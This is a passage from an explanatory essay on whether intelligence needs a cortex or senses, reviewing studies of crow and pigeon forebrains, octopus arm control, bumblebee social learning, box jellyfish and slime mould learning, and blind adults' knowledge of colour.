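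A raven has about 1.2 billion pallial neurons and a kea 1.28 billion, whereas a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that the number of associative neurons, those between the sensory and motor areas, matters most for complex cognition. Crows have about as many of these as a chimpanzee has neurons in its prefrontal cortex. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours the crow, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

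Comparing birds with one another avoids that problem. An ostrich's brain is 2.5 times as large as a crow's but has only half as many associative neurons. In a study of 111 bird species, the number of pallial neurons predicted complex cognition better than the other measures. These are correlations, but they help explain why brain weight is a poor guide when brains are built so differently.

### Do birds have a cortex in another shape?

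Someone who believes intelligence requires a cortex can argue that birds have one, rather than deny that they behave intelligently. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten noticed that the bird forebrain is wired much like the mammalian one. He proposed that both had inherited the same types of neuron from a common ancestor. In a later version of this idea, these neurons were clustered in the ancestor, and the clusters became layers in mammals but remained clusters in birds. If this is right, birds have a cortex, and their intelligence is not evidence that intelligence is possible without one.

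Stacho and colleagues seemed to strengthen this view in 2020. They traced nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls with dyes and with polarised light, which reveals the fibres' direction. In the sensory areas, the fibres crossed at right angles and formed layers and columns, much as in the neocortex. These areas make up more than half of the pallium's volume.

The areas for association and movement showed no such pattern. They include the NCL, which birds need for the tasks that most resemble planning and reasoning. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that a neocortex-like structure may be an excellent way to represent sensory information but is dispensable for complex cognition. The evidence supports the slightly narrower claim that the area most like the prefrontal cortex can work without layers. Every clever bird has layered sensory areas that supply the NCL with information,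 so evidence from birds can't show that complex cognition is possible without any layered circuits.

Three papers in the same issue of *Science* bear on whether the resemblance is inherited. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if birds and mammals inherited their sensory circuits from one ancestor, the circuits should develop in the same way. They injected chick embryos on the fourth, sixth or eighth day with a substance that dividing cells take up, which labelled neurons born around that time. Once the brains had matured, they located the labelled neurons and compared the results with existing findings in mice.

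Neurons formed in a different order in chicks than in mice. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the first neurons to form became the ones that receive signals from the thalamus. In the mouse cortex, other neurons form before those, and the neurons that combine signals form last. In the chick's hyperpallium, the time when a neuron formed did not predict its role. The dorsal ventricular ridge also grows from a part of the embryonic pallium that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell.

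The team then compared gene activity in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons, all born early in development. The inhibitory neurons, which reduce activity in other cells, were very similar in the two species. Most of the excitatory neurons, which carry signals through the sensory circuits, had no close match. The one chick type that resembled mouse neurons occurred mainly in the mesopallium, which the team places outside the basic three-station circuit.

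Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals evolved separately and converged on a similar design. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The conclusion depends on assuming that homologous circuits must develop alike. But evolution can change how an embryo builds a structure without changing the structure itself, and the team concedes that its methods can't definitively rule out common descent. It considers convergence the simpler explanation, partly because nobody has found such circuits in amphibians, and an early claim to have found them in fish did not hold up.

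The other two papers show that the answer varies by cell type. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, are also shared, but those elsewhere in the pallium have diverged. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. Both papers report that neurons in the bird's mesopallium resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

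Zaremba and colleagues also found that neurons in the hyperpallium and in the nidopallium, a part of the ridge, start in different places but become more alike late in development. A neuron's place of origin therefore doesn't always determine what it becomes. Someone who believes in common descent could use this to question how much weight developmental differences deserve. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues interpret the similarity as another case of convergence, this time within a single brain. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the teams are not entirely independent.

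In her doctoral thesis, *Development and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes* (2025), Zaremba argues that the data largely fail to support the homologies that Karten's followers proposed from wiring. She doesn't replace them with another simple set of matches. Some types of neuron are shared, even where they now sit in different regions, and others have diverged. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* notes that researchers still disagree even about how many basic divisions the pallium has.

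The phrase "a cortex in another shape" could mean that birds inherited the mammalian cortex's sensory circuits and merely rearranged them, or that they evolved other structures with much the same functions. The 2025 results count against the first idea and support the second. But anyone who counts those structures as a cortex, like anyone who counts the mushroom body as one, has fallen back on the weaker claim that intelligence needs something that does the neocortex's job, and birds are consistent with that claim.

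### Four proposed requirements

Güntürkün and colleagues try to say what that something might be. They propose four features that clever birds and clever mammals share:

- a large number of associative neurons in the pallium
- an area that works like the prefrontal cortex
- a dense supply of dopamine to the association areas
- working memory that relies on changing patterns of activity, with short bursts of firing instead of a constant signal

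They argue that birds and mammals evolved these features independently, and that a solution that evolved twice may be hard to replace. They call the list speculative and expect others to add to it.

Convergence is better evidence than a similarity between close relatives, which may share a trait only because their ancestor had it. But birds and mammals are only two lineages, and both inherited a vertebrate brain with a pallium, similar inhibitory neurons and a similar striatum. Lineages that start with the same parts may arrive at the same design because it is the easiest one to build from them, even if other parts would have allowed a different one.

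Crocodiles have a small NCL with a dense supply of dopamine, but nobody has reported cognition in reptiles at the level of corvids. The area and its dopamine are therefore not enough for complex cognition. Both may have appeared in the common ancestor of birds and crocodiles, long before any bird was clever, in which case they did not evolve to support complex cognition. Neither point shows that an animal could be clever without them.

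The experiments on NCL damage show that a bird relies on its NCL, just as similar experiments show that a monkey relies on its prefrontal cortex. They don't show that all animals need such a region. Edinger's successors mistook what mammals rely on for what every animal needs, and a list of requirements based on birds and mammals could repeat that mistake on a larger scale.

In mammals, the hippocampus and cortex work together during sleep to store memories. This process involves characteristic rhythms and a connection between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Birds lack both the rhythms and the connection, yet some remember large numbers of food stores. Someone who had studied only mammals might have assumed that those rhythms were required.

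Each feature is also more plausible as a requirement when it is described broadly. An animal that solves a problem in several steps must keep track of what it is doing, so some form of working memory is almost part of the definition of complex cognition. It is much less obvious that the feedback has to come from dopamine rather than another chemical. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest comparing the wiring of related species that differ in cognitive ability, which would help separate the features that matter from those that all birds or all mammals happen to have. They also ask whether their list holds outside the vertebrates. An animal with complex cognition that lacked one of the four features would show that the feature is not required.

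### Fish pain and the missing cortex

The old form of argument still appears in the dispute about whether fish feel pain. In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), the neuroscientist Brian Key starts from the principle that structure determines function. He attributes the human feeling of pain to part of the cortex and identifies the main features of that part's cells, circuits and connections. Fish lack these features, so he concludes that they can't feel pain.

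Key is more careful than Edinger was. He looks for particular kinds of circuit, not just a neocortex, and in an earlier paper he accepted that birds have the architecture that feeling requires. The weak step in his argument is inferring how any animal must feel pain from how humans do. Dozens of researchers replied, including Anil Seth in *Why fish pain cannot and should not be ruled out* and Helmut Segner in *Why babies do not feel pain*. Segner's title is an ironic reference to another conclusion that people had drawn from anatomy.

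The NCL is a good reason to distrust that step, because it performs the same function in birds as a differently built and probably unrelated area does in mammals. It is not evidence that fish feel pain. Such evidence would have to be either responses to injury that reflexes can't explain or a structure in the fish brain that performs the functions pain requires.

Pain also needs separate treatment because it is a feeling, not an ability. It is harder to check whether an injured fish feels anything than whether a crow gets the meat, since an animal might pull away from harm without feeling it. Kirsch and colleagues similarly chose to study insight in birds because they considered consciousness extremely difficult to test in animals. Fish might still learn and solve problems even if Key is right that they never feel pain, and they could suffer without being clever if he is wrong.

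## Intelligent animals without a backbone

Octopuses, bees and jellyfish are much more distantly related to mammals than birds are, so they are a better test of which parts of a brain intelligence requires. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith writes in *The Mind of an Octopus* that the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived about 600 million years ago. It was probably a flat, worm-like creature with a simple nervous system and not much of a brain, so octopuses and vertebrates evolved their large brains separately.

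These organisms also differ greatly in how much nervous tissue they have. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, close to the range for dogs. A honeybee has about 950,000, according to *Multimodal Information Processing and Associative Learning in the Insect Brain*. A box jellyfish has no central brain, and a slime mould has no neurons at all.

### How an octopus divides its nervous system

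An octopus's central brain forms a ring around the oesophagus, and most of the animal's neurons lie elsewhere. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, puts 45 to 50 million neurons in the central brain, 120 to 180 million in the two optic lobes and 350 million in the arms. Biologists differ on whether to count the optic lobes as part of the central brain, which probably explains why Godfrey-Smith gives the arms only about twice as many neurons as the brain.

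Each optic lobe processes signals from the eye on its own side. The central brain combines information from the rest of the nervous system and chooses which action to start or stop. It includes the basal lobes, the highest centres for movement. Electrically stimulating one part of these lobes makes the arms walk, and stimulating another makes the animal swim. The brain also contains the vertical lobes, which are important for visual memory. An octopus that learns a task with one eye can later do it with the other, though less well. Removing tissue from the vertical lobes impairs this transfer in proportion to the amount removed.

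Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect an octopus's brain, optic lobes and arms, which suggests that the arms do much of their own processing. The suckers on a severed arm still grasped whatever touched them for up to three hours, and a freshly severed arm pulled away from a pinprick. These reflexes don't show that an arm can think. But isolated arms also respond to stimulation with movements almost identical to those of an intact octopus, so the brain seems to trigger a movement while the arm controls the details.

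The human brain contains maps of the body, in which the cells follow the arrangement of the body parts. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* (Levy and Hochner, 2017) describes such maps as the way animals with skeletons match sensory information to the right movement. An octopus arm has no joints and can bend, stretch or twist at any point, so a map of its positions would have to be far more complicated. Experimenters who stimulated the basal lobes found no sign of such a map. Stimulation made several arms perform the same movement together, and never moved a single chosen arm. It was therefore unclear whether an octopus could use what it saw to steer one arm.

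### A maze for one arm

Tamar Gutnick, Ruth Byrne, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba tested this in 2011. *hand hand hand hand hand hand hand hand* (2011), a post on the science blog NeuroDojo, explains that earlier researchers had taught octopuses to attack things they saw and to tell objects apart by touch, but had never managed to teach them a task that needed both sight and touch.

In one experiment, an octopus had to put an arm up a tube and into one of three compartments, only one of which held food. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so its chemical sensors could not lead it to the food. The octopus could see the food, though, because the maze was transparent. Six of the seven octopuses learned the task, each taking at least 60 trials. When the experimenters blacked out the compartments, the trained animals did no better than chance, so they had been using sight rather than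 some unnoticed cue from the apparatus.

Godfrey-Smith notes that the arm crawled and felt its way along even in successful trials, so the brain seems to have set the overall path while the arm handled the details.

In a later experiment, the brain had to use information from the arm. Gutnick, Zullo and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Peripheral Sensory Information for Central Nervous Control of Arm Movement*, gave octopuses mazes with two branches, which they had to tell apart by touch or by the arm's position. Five of six octopuses learned to choose by texture, according to *Do octopuses’ arms have a mind of their own?*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. Once an octopus had learned either kind of maze, it could also solve it with arms it had not used before. If each arm learned independently, a new arm would have had to learn the maze again. The octopus had apparently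 stored what it learned in its brain, although Gutnick doesn't know where.

*How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* suggests that the arms may still do some searching without the brain. Octopuses felt for an object hidden under a dome, often with three to five arms at once, while the other arms held on to the outside. Their sweeping movements were only moderately good at finding the object. An experimenter who only watches the animal can't tell for certain whether the arms control these sweeps themselves.

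### Laboratory results and aquarium stories

Octopuses' reputation for cleverness rests largely on stories. Godfrey-Smith reports that in the laboratory they can navigate simple mazes, use landmarks to choose the better route to a reward, and unscrew jars, even from the inside. But he adds that they learn all these tasks slowly, and he calls the experimental results mixed.

The stories about octopuses are more striking. In at least two aquariums, octopuses learned to put out the lights by squirting water at the bulbs, and an octopus in New Zealand regularly soaked a staff member it seemed to dislike. Godfrey-Smith and the biologist David Scheel both have the impression that octopuses time their escapes for when nobody is watching. Godfrey-Smith gives less weight to octopuses' famous night raids on neighbouring tanks, because moving between tanks is not very different from moving between tide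 pools.

Stories like these are hard to interpret because people remember the squirt that hit the lamp and forget those that hit nothing. An octopus that disliked bright light might also have squirted the bulb by accident and done it again because darkness followed. This would still be learning, but it wouldn't require the octopus to understand electricity or its keepers.

Experimenters have confirmed a few of the stories. At the Seattle Aquarium in 2010, Roland Anderson and colleagues had one keeper feed eight giant Pacific octopuses and another touch them with a bristly stick. After two weeks, all eight behaved differently towards the two people, who wore identical uniforms. This shows that octopuses can tell individual humans apart, but not that they hold grudges. Researchers studying play have also found that some octopuses repeatedly blow floating bottles around their tanks.

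In *Pull or Push?*, Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016) tested problem-solving more directly. They first taught seven octopuses to open an L-shaped container to get food. The octopuses then had to bring the container through a tightly fitting hole in a clear partition, which required them to combine pulling with letting go or pushing. The experiment had five levels, and an octopus advanced only after meeting a set standard. The experimenters recorded failures as well as successes. The results show that an octopus can adapt a familiar action to a new obstacle, but they are not evidence of sudden insight, because training clearly helped.

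### Does the octopus share the features of clever vertebrates?

Neuroscientists can't yet say whether octopuses have all four of the features that Güntürkün and colleagues identified in clever birds and mammals. Scientific American's *Do octopus brains work like humans’*, from April 2026, reports that it is still difficult to record from many single neurons in a living octopus. The animal has no skull to hold electrodes in place, and it is likely to pull out anything that sticks out of its head. This makes it very hard to find out whether its working memory relies on changing patterns of activity, as it does in birds and mammals.

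Hochner's team partly mapped the connections in the octopus's vertical lobe and found many small, simple neurons. They think each may do the work of a single branch of a more complex mammalian neuron. If so, an octopus with as many neurons as a dog might have much less processing power. Some areas of the octopus brain also strengthen connections between neurons in a way that resembles memory formation in mammals, but using different molecules.

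Dopamine, the feedback signal in birds and mammals, also acts differently in at least one part of the octopus. Amy Courtney and William Schafer found a receptor in its visual system that dopamine opens directly, letting charged particles flow into or out of the cell. In vertebrates, dopamine receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. This difference is a reason not to treat the vertebrate mechanism as the only possible one, though one receptor doesn't show how an octopus learns from reward.

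The octopus visual system also has similarities to that of mammals. In 2022, Cristopher Niell's team found a previously unknown layered arrangement in the octopus's optic lobe. Like the mammalian visual cortex, the octopus brain has a map of visual space and some neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle. Octopuses, like crows, therefore don't show that intelligence is possible without layered sensory circuits.

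### Bees that roll balls

Bees, like octopuses, lack a neocortex. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Loukola, Perry and colleagues taught bumblebees to move a small ball to a target for sugar water, a task very unlike feeding from a flower.

In the main experiment, three balls sat at different distances from the target, and a trained bee always moved the farthest one. Some untrained bees watched this demonstration, others saw a hidden magnet move the ball with no bee present, and a third group saw no demonstration. Bees that watched another bee learned best. Those that saw the magnet did worse, and only a few with no demonstration found the solution, according to Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*.

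The bees did not copy exactly what they saw. Most successful bees moved the ball nearest to the target, even when it was black and the demonstrator's ball had been yellow. The Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017) reports that in an earlier experiment a model bee on a stick pushed the ball forwards, but the bees preferred to walk backwards and pull it. Loukola and colleagues concluded that the bees had improved on the technique.

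The colour test shows that the bees had not merely learned to associate yellow balls with sugar, but it doesn't show that they compared the routes and chose the shortest. A bee that waits near the place where sugar appears will tend to meet the nearest ball first. The bees that pulled a ball may also have applied an old movement to a new object, as the New Caledonian crows may have done with the sticks. The bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson points out in Science News that bees walk backwards when they drag nesting material.

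Bees learned less from watching a magnet move the ball than from watching another bee move it. *Social learning and culture in bees* (Nityananda, 2024) explains this difference without assuming that bees have any special understanding of one another. Bumblebees notice and approach other bumblebees even before they have foraged. A demonstrator therefore draws the observer to the right place, and the observer then learns by ordinary association what leads to sugar.

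*Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* supports this explanation for another task, in which bees pulled a string to bring food within reach. A minority solved it without training or a demonstration. Bees learned from watching other bees but not from watching a human pull the string. When the experimenters moved the string to a new place, the bees that had learned by watching were no longer drawn to it, so they had apparently learned more about where to go than about what to do. To pull the string, a bee may only need to notice that each tug brings the food closer, and many birds and dogs probably solve such tasks the same way.

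### Recognising by touch what they have seen

In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka studied how bees store what they learn about an object. They trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres by pairing one shape with sugar. Some bees learned in the light, with the objects sealed inside clear dishes so that the bees could see but not touch them. These bees then took a test in the dark, where they could touch the objects but not see them. Other bees learned by touch in the dark and took the test by sight.

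The bees preferred the rewarded shape in both directions. The experiment used 44 bees, according to BBC Science Focus' *When bees can’t see, the humble bumble can make do*. As a control, the experimenters also trained bees in the dark with the shapes out of reach. These bees showed no preference when they later saw the shapes in the light, according to Cosmos' *Bees are even smarter than we thought*. If they had picked up a scent or some other hidden cue in the dark, they should still have preferred the rewarded shape.

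The bees may form an amodal representation of shape, meaning one that is not in the format of any particular sense. Alternatively, they may have a visual memory and a separate way of translating touch into it. They had used both senses before the experiment, so they might have learned such translations while handling flowers. Both explanations describe how an animal uses two senses, so neither involves a mind without senses.

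A bee might also recognise only one feature that both senses can detect, such as an edge or a corner. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* raises a similar doubt about an earlier result, in which bees that had learned an arrangement of scents then preferred a visual pattern with the same arrangement. The way the bees moved over the scents made it less likely that they had traced the whole arrangement and formed an idea of its shape.

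Chittka adds in Cosmos that a memory for shapes doesn't by itself demonstrate awareness. In Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, Solvi also warns that the result doesn't mean bees experience the world as people do.

### A puzzle no bee solved alone

Bees can also learn things from each other that they apparently can't work out alone. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box with sugar water under a clear lid. To open it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Only pushing the red tab led directly to the reward.

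Three colonies had access to closed boxes without a demonstrator, two of them for 36 hours over 12 days and the other for 72 hours over 24 days, and no bee opened a box. Bumblebees can learn to open simpler boxes without a demonstrator. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 13 bees in two colonies did so with a box that needed only one push.

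Even the demonstrators were hard to train. They ignored the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it, which was later removed in stages. Training took about two days per bee. Each of 15 untrained observers then foraged alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Five of them later opened the box on their own in a test where it held no reward, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab. Only two went on to open ten or more boxes.

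All five successful observers had watched demonstrators that "squeezed", pushing between the two tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five observers whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned the task. Bridges and colleagues suggest that squeezing made the two steps more like one, which made it easier to associate the blue tab with the sugar. Observers that followed right behind a squeezing bee made much the same movement without having to imitate it deliberately. But the sample was small. Ten of the fifteen observers had squeezing demonstrators, so even if the technique made no difference, all five successes would fall among those ten about one time in twelve.

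Nityananda accepts that the bees learned the sequence but explains it with familiar mechanisms. In his account, the demonstrator attracted the observer to the box, the observer probably got some of the sugar, and it learned the rest by association. The bees' success would then be evidence of how much association can achieve. He also notes that successful observers did not follow their demonstrators significantly more than unsuccessful ones did, which makes close imitation less likely.

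Nityananda also denies that the result demonstrates cumulative culture, in which animals improve on what they learn from others. The experimenters invented the technique, and the observers didn't improve it. Bridges and colleagues make the narrower claim that bees can socially learn something they could not discover alone, and they concede that one bee in a million might discover it.

Bees may also change their method partway through a task. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* reports that bumblebees first learned to compare objects, but after long training began repeating a choice if it had just been rewarded and switching if it hadn't. Researchers therefore can't tell from a bee's correct choices which method it is using. Giurfa (2012), in *Social Learning in Insects*, argues that the important question is how insects achieve their feats,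 not whether they do.

How the bees solved these tasks matters less, though, for whether intelligence requires a cortex. A general ability to associate actions with results, which works for strings, balls and boxes, helps an animal reach goals in unfamiliar settings, so it makes bees intelligent to some degree under Legg and Hutter's definition. Someone who thinks intelligence requires reasoning can still object that these experiments don't show that bees reason.

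### Learning without a central brain

The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora* has a far simpler nervous system than a bee. It has no central brain, but it has four structures called rhopalia, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. The animal hunts among mangrove roots, which can damage its soft body. It judges a root's distance by its contrast, because distant roots look fainter in murky water.

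In *Associative learning in the box jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora*, Bielecki, Dam Nielsen and colleagues (2023) put jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The faint grey stripes looked like distant roots, so the animals swam too close and bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they were keeping about 50 per cent farther from the wall and touching it half as often. In a tank with bold stripes the jellyfish avoided the wall from the start, and in a plain grey tank they kept hitting it. Neither group improved, so the learning seemed to require both seeing stripes and hitting the wall.

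A simpler possible explanation for the tank results is that collisions make a jellyfish react more strongly to everything it sees, so it avoids the stripes without having linked them to the wall. The plain tank can't rule this out, because it contained nothing to see. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing the effects of bumps that coincide with the stripes and bumps that come at unrelated times.

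The team also showed moving grey bars to rhopalia they had removed from the animals. At first the rhopalia didn't respond with the signals that make a jellyfish swerve, but they did after the team had paired the bars with weak electrical pulses, which stood in for collisions. This suggests that the learning happens inside the rhopalium and needs neither a central brain nor the rest of the animal.

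The ability is very limited. The jellyfish adjusted a response it already had to a danger it often meets, and the experiment didn't test whether it could solve an unfamiliar problem. The experiment shows that learning from experience can occur in about a thousand neurons, but not that intelligence across many settings can.

### Is a slime mould solving a maze?

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which is not an animal, spends part of its life as a single giant cell with many nuclei, spreading across surfaces as a network of tubes. In *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth let pieces of it grow together to fill a small maze, then put food at two points. The organism withdrew from the dead ends and eventually left a thick tube connecting the two food sources by the shortest route, or by either of two routes when their lengths were nearly equal. Nakagaki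 and colleagues called this a primitive form of intelligence.

Someone who thinks this is cognition can cite Byrne's broad definition, which covers all information processing. The slime mould detects the food, information about the layout affects its shape, and the result helps it feed. Excluding it just because it has no neurons would repeat the mistake that Edinger's followers made about birds.

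Other experiments strengthen this argument. Reid, Latty and colleagues reported in 2012 that a slime mould avoids its own slime trail, which helps it escape a U-shaped trap and reach food. When they covered the whole surface with slime, so that the trail no longer marked where the organism had been, far fewer slime moulds reached the food. In 2016 Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge containing a bitter but harmless substance. The organisms hesitated at first, crossed more readily after several days, and became cautious again after a break. This is habituation, a simple form of learning in which an organism stops responding to something that repeatedly proves harmless.

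Someone who denies that the slime mould's maze-solving is cognition can point to how it finds the shortest route. Fluid flows back and forth through its tubes, and a short route carries more flow than a long one. Tubes with more flow thicken and those with less wither, so no part of the organism has to represent the maze or compare the routes. An electric current also divides among wires according to their resistance, and people don't usually call that problem-solving. On this evidence, the slime mould meets neither Webb's definition, which requires using a model of the world, nor Bayne's requirement that a thinker can recombine concepts.

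The physical explanation doesn't settle the matter by itself, since neurons obey physics too. A better test is whether the organism's past changes how it responds, in a way that serves its needs. The maze is weak evidence of this, because the tubes could be responding only to the present flow. Habituation is better evidence, and it makes "cognition" in the broad sense a reasonable description. But thought requires concepts on Chalmers's definition, and none of these experiments gives a reason to attribute thought to a slime mould.

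### What these organisms say about the three claims

The octopus, which has no neocortex, is the strongest case here against the claim that intelligence requires one. Octopuses learned to steer an arm by sight, to fetch a container through a hole and to tell two keepers apart. Their slow learning makes them seem less intelligent, but the claim implies that they shouldn't be intelligent at all. A defender of the claim could count only planning that succeeds on the first attempt as intelligence. Octopuses haven't shown this in controlled experiments, but crows, which also lack a neocortex, might have when they used one stick to fetch another.

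The weaker claim, that intelligence needs something that does the cortex's job, is harder to refute. Carls-Diamante suggests that parts of the octopus brain may relay information much as the vertebrate thalamus does, and the vertical lobes help store and share visual memories. The mushroom bodies of bees combine signals and form associations. Jellyfish and slime moulds lack a comparable centre, but their behaviour is also much less flexible, so they are poor evidence that a highly intelligent animal could do without one.

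These organisms all sense their surroundings, so none of them refutes the claim that intelligence needs senses. About a quarter to a third of an octopus's neurons are in its optic lobes, and many of those in its arms deal with touch and taste. Large parts of a bee's brain process sight and smell. The jellyfish learns inside the organs that hold its eyes, and even the slime mould has to detect food sources before it can connect them. A counterexample is unlikely to have evolved, because an animal that could detect nothing would struggle to find food or avoid danger.

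## People who lack a sense, mental images or much of the cortex

People who lack a sense can live long lives with help from others, and can describe what they know and experience. Their cases are therefore the most direct evidence of what a mind can do without that sense. But Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, so each case tests only part of the claim that intelligence needs the senses.

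### What blind adults know about colour and animals

People can learn more about colour without sight than John Locke thought. The psychologists Landau and Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect them. Locke had argued that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour, and that someone born blind could learn to call marigolds yellow while believing that "yellow" described their texture.

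In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested what blind and sighted adults know about how animals look. They compared 20 adults who had been blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and used another 35 sighted people as a further comparison group. Participants read animal names on cards, in Braille or in print. They ranked animals by size and height, and sorted 30 of them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked the odd one out by shape from sets of three, and chose whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

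Blind and sighted people made similar piles for shape (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and texture (0.77), but much less similar ones for colour (0.35). Sighted people consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, whereas blind people formed no such colour groups. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, but only the sighted group consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows.

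Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, rather than remembering sighted people's descriptions. If they relied on descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted participants could label their colour piles in a word or two but struggled to describe their shape piles. Blind participants did worst on colour. Asked for the odd one out among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. Inference worked better for sharks, which 55 per cent of blind participants correctly said have scales. Most sighted people said skin, probably because the scales are too fine to see easily.

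Locke would have explained the colour result differently. Blind people have felt shapes, he would have said, so the word "round" connects with something they have experienced, but "white" connects only with other words. Kim and colleagues can't fully rule this out. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) propose instead that everyday language is a poor guide to the typical colours of animals. People may rarely mention a colour even if they can easily describe it when asked. If they are right, the blind participants may simply have had few chances to hear the facts.

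Blind people may also know the colour of something without making much use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but didn't sort them by colour. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which people mimed words. Blind people mimed animals and objects too large to handle less often than sighted people did, but there was no such difference for objects people can handle. This suggests that blind people know most about things they have touched.

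People born blind seem to reason about colour much as sighted people do, even when they know less about the colours of particular objects. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and were less likely to expect this of two books.

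The experimenters then asked participants to imagine discovering an island with unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that the inhabitants used for power. Participants judged how likely it was that the next object of each kind would have the same colour, and the blind and sighted groups again answered similarly. Neither group could have remembered facts about these imaginary objects, so both must have applied a general understanding of why things have the colours they do. When asked to explain the colours of things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

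The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza, quoted in the Harvard Gazette (2019), compares how blind people learn about red to how everyone learns about quarks or justice, which nobody can see. Language models trained only on text can also name the colours of common objects, but blind adults have spent their lives touching, hearing and moving among the things that language describes.

Brain scans suggest that sighted people store colour knowledge in two forms. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020) compared sighted people with people who had been blind from birth or early life. According to the summary in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023), the posterior fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain, represented the colours of objects only in sighted people, while a region towards the front of the temporal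 lobe represented them in both groups. Since the representation in the second region doesn't depend on having seen colours, it may be amodal, like the one bees may have of shapes.

These findings count against the strictest form of concept empiricism, according to which a person must have seen colours to have a concept of colour. They don't rule out the broader claim that some sensory experience is necessary, because everyone in these experiments had hearing and touch.

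### Language in the visual cortex

People born blind still have a visual cortex, so their intelligence isn't evidence that people can be intelligent without one. But how the visual cortex functions in blind people is relevant to whether "sensory cortex" is the right name for it.

In 2011 Bedny and colleagues reported that in adults born blind, parts of the visual cortex behave much like classical language areas. According to *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*, these visual areas respond more strongly to more complex language. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* found that in people born blind, activity in several visual areas was more closely linked to activity in Broca's area, a language area in the frontal lobe.

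Using the visual cortex for language may help blind people. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that they understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do. But it also mentions a simpler explanation, which is that blind people may get more practice because they have to rely more on a speaker's words, while sighted people often use what they see to work out the meaning. Activity in the visual cortex might also reflect the sound of speech, not only its meaning. *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind* reports that cells there synchronise with the timing of speech.

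Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that the visual cortex of blind people takes on a new function. They say an area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby contributes to behaviour. Greater activity doesn't meet this standard, because a weak input that everyone has may have become stronger. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch, for example, also activate the "visual" area that recognises written words. Another area, which responds when sighted people see body parts, also responds when blind people recognise them by touch. This area seems to perform the same function with information from a different sense.

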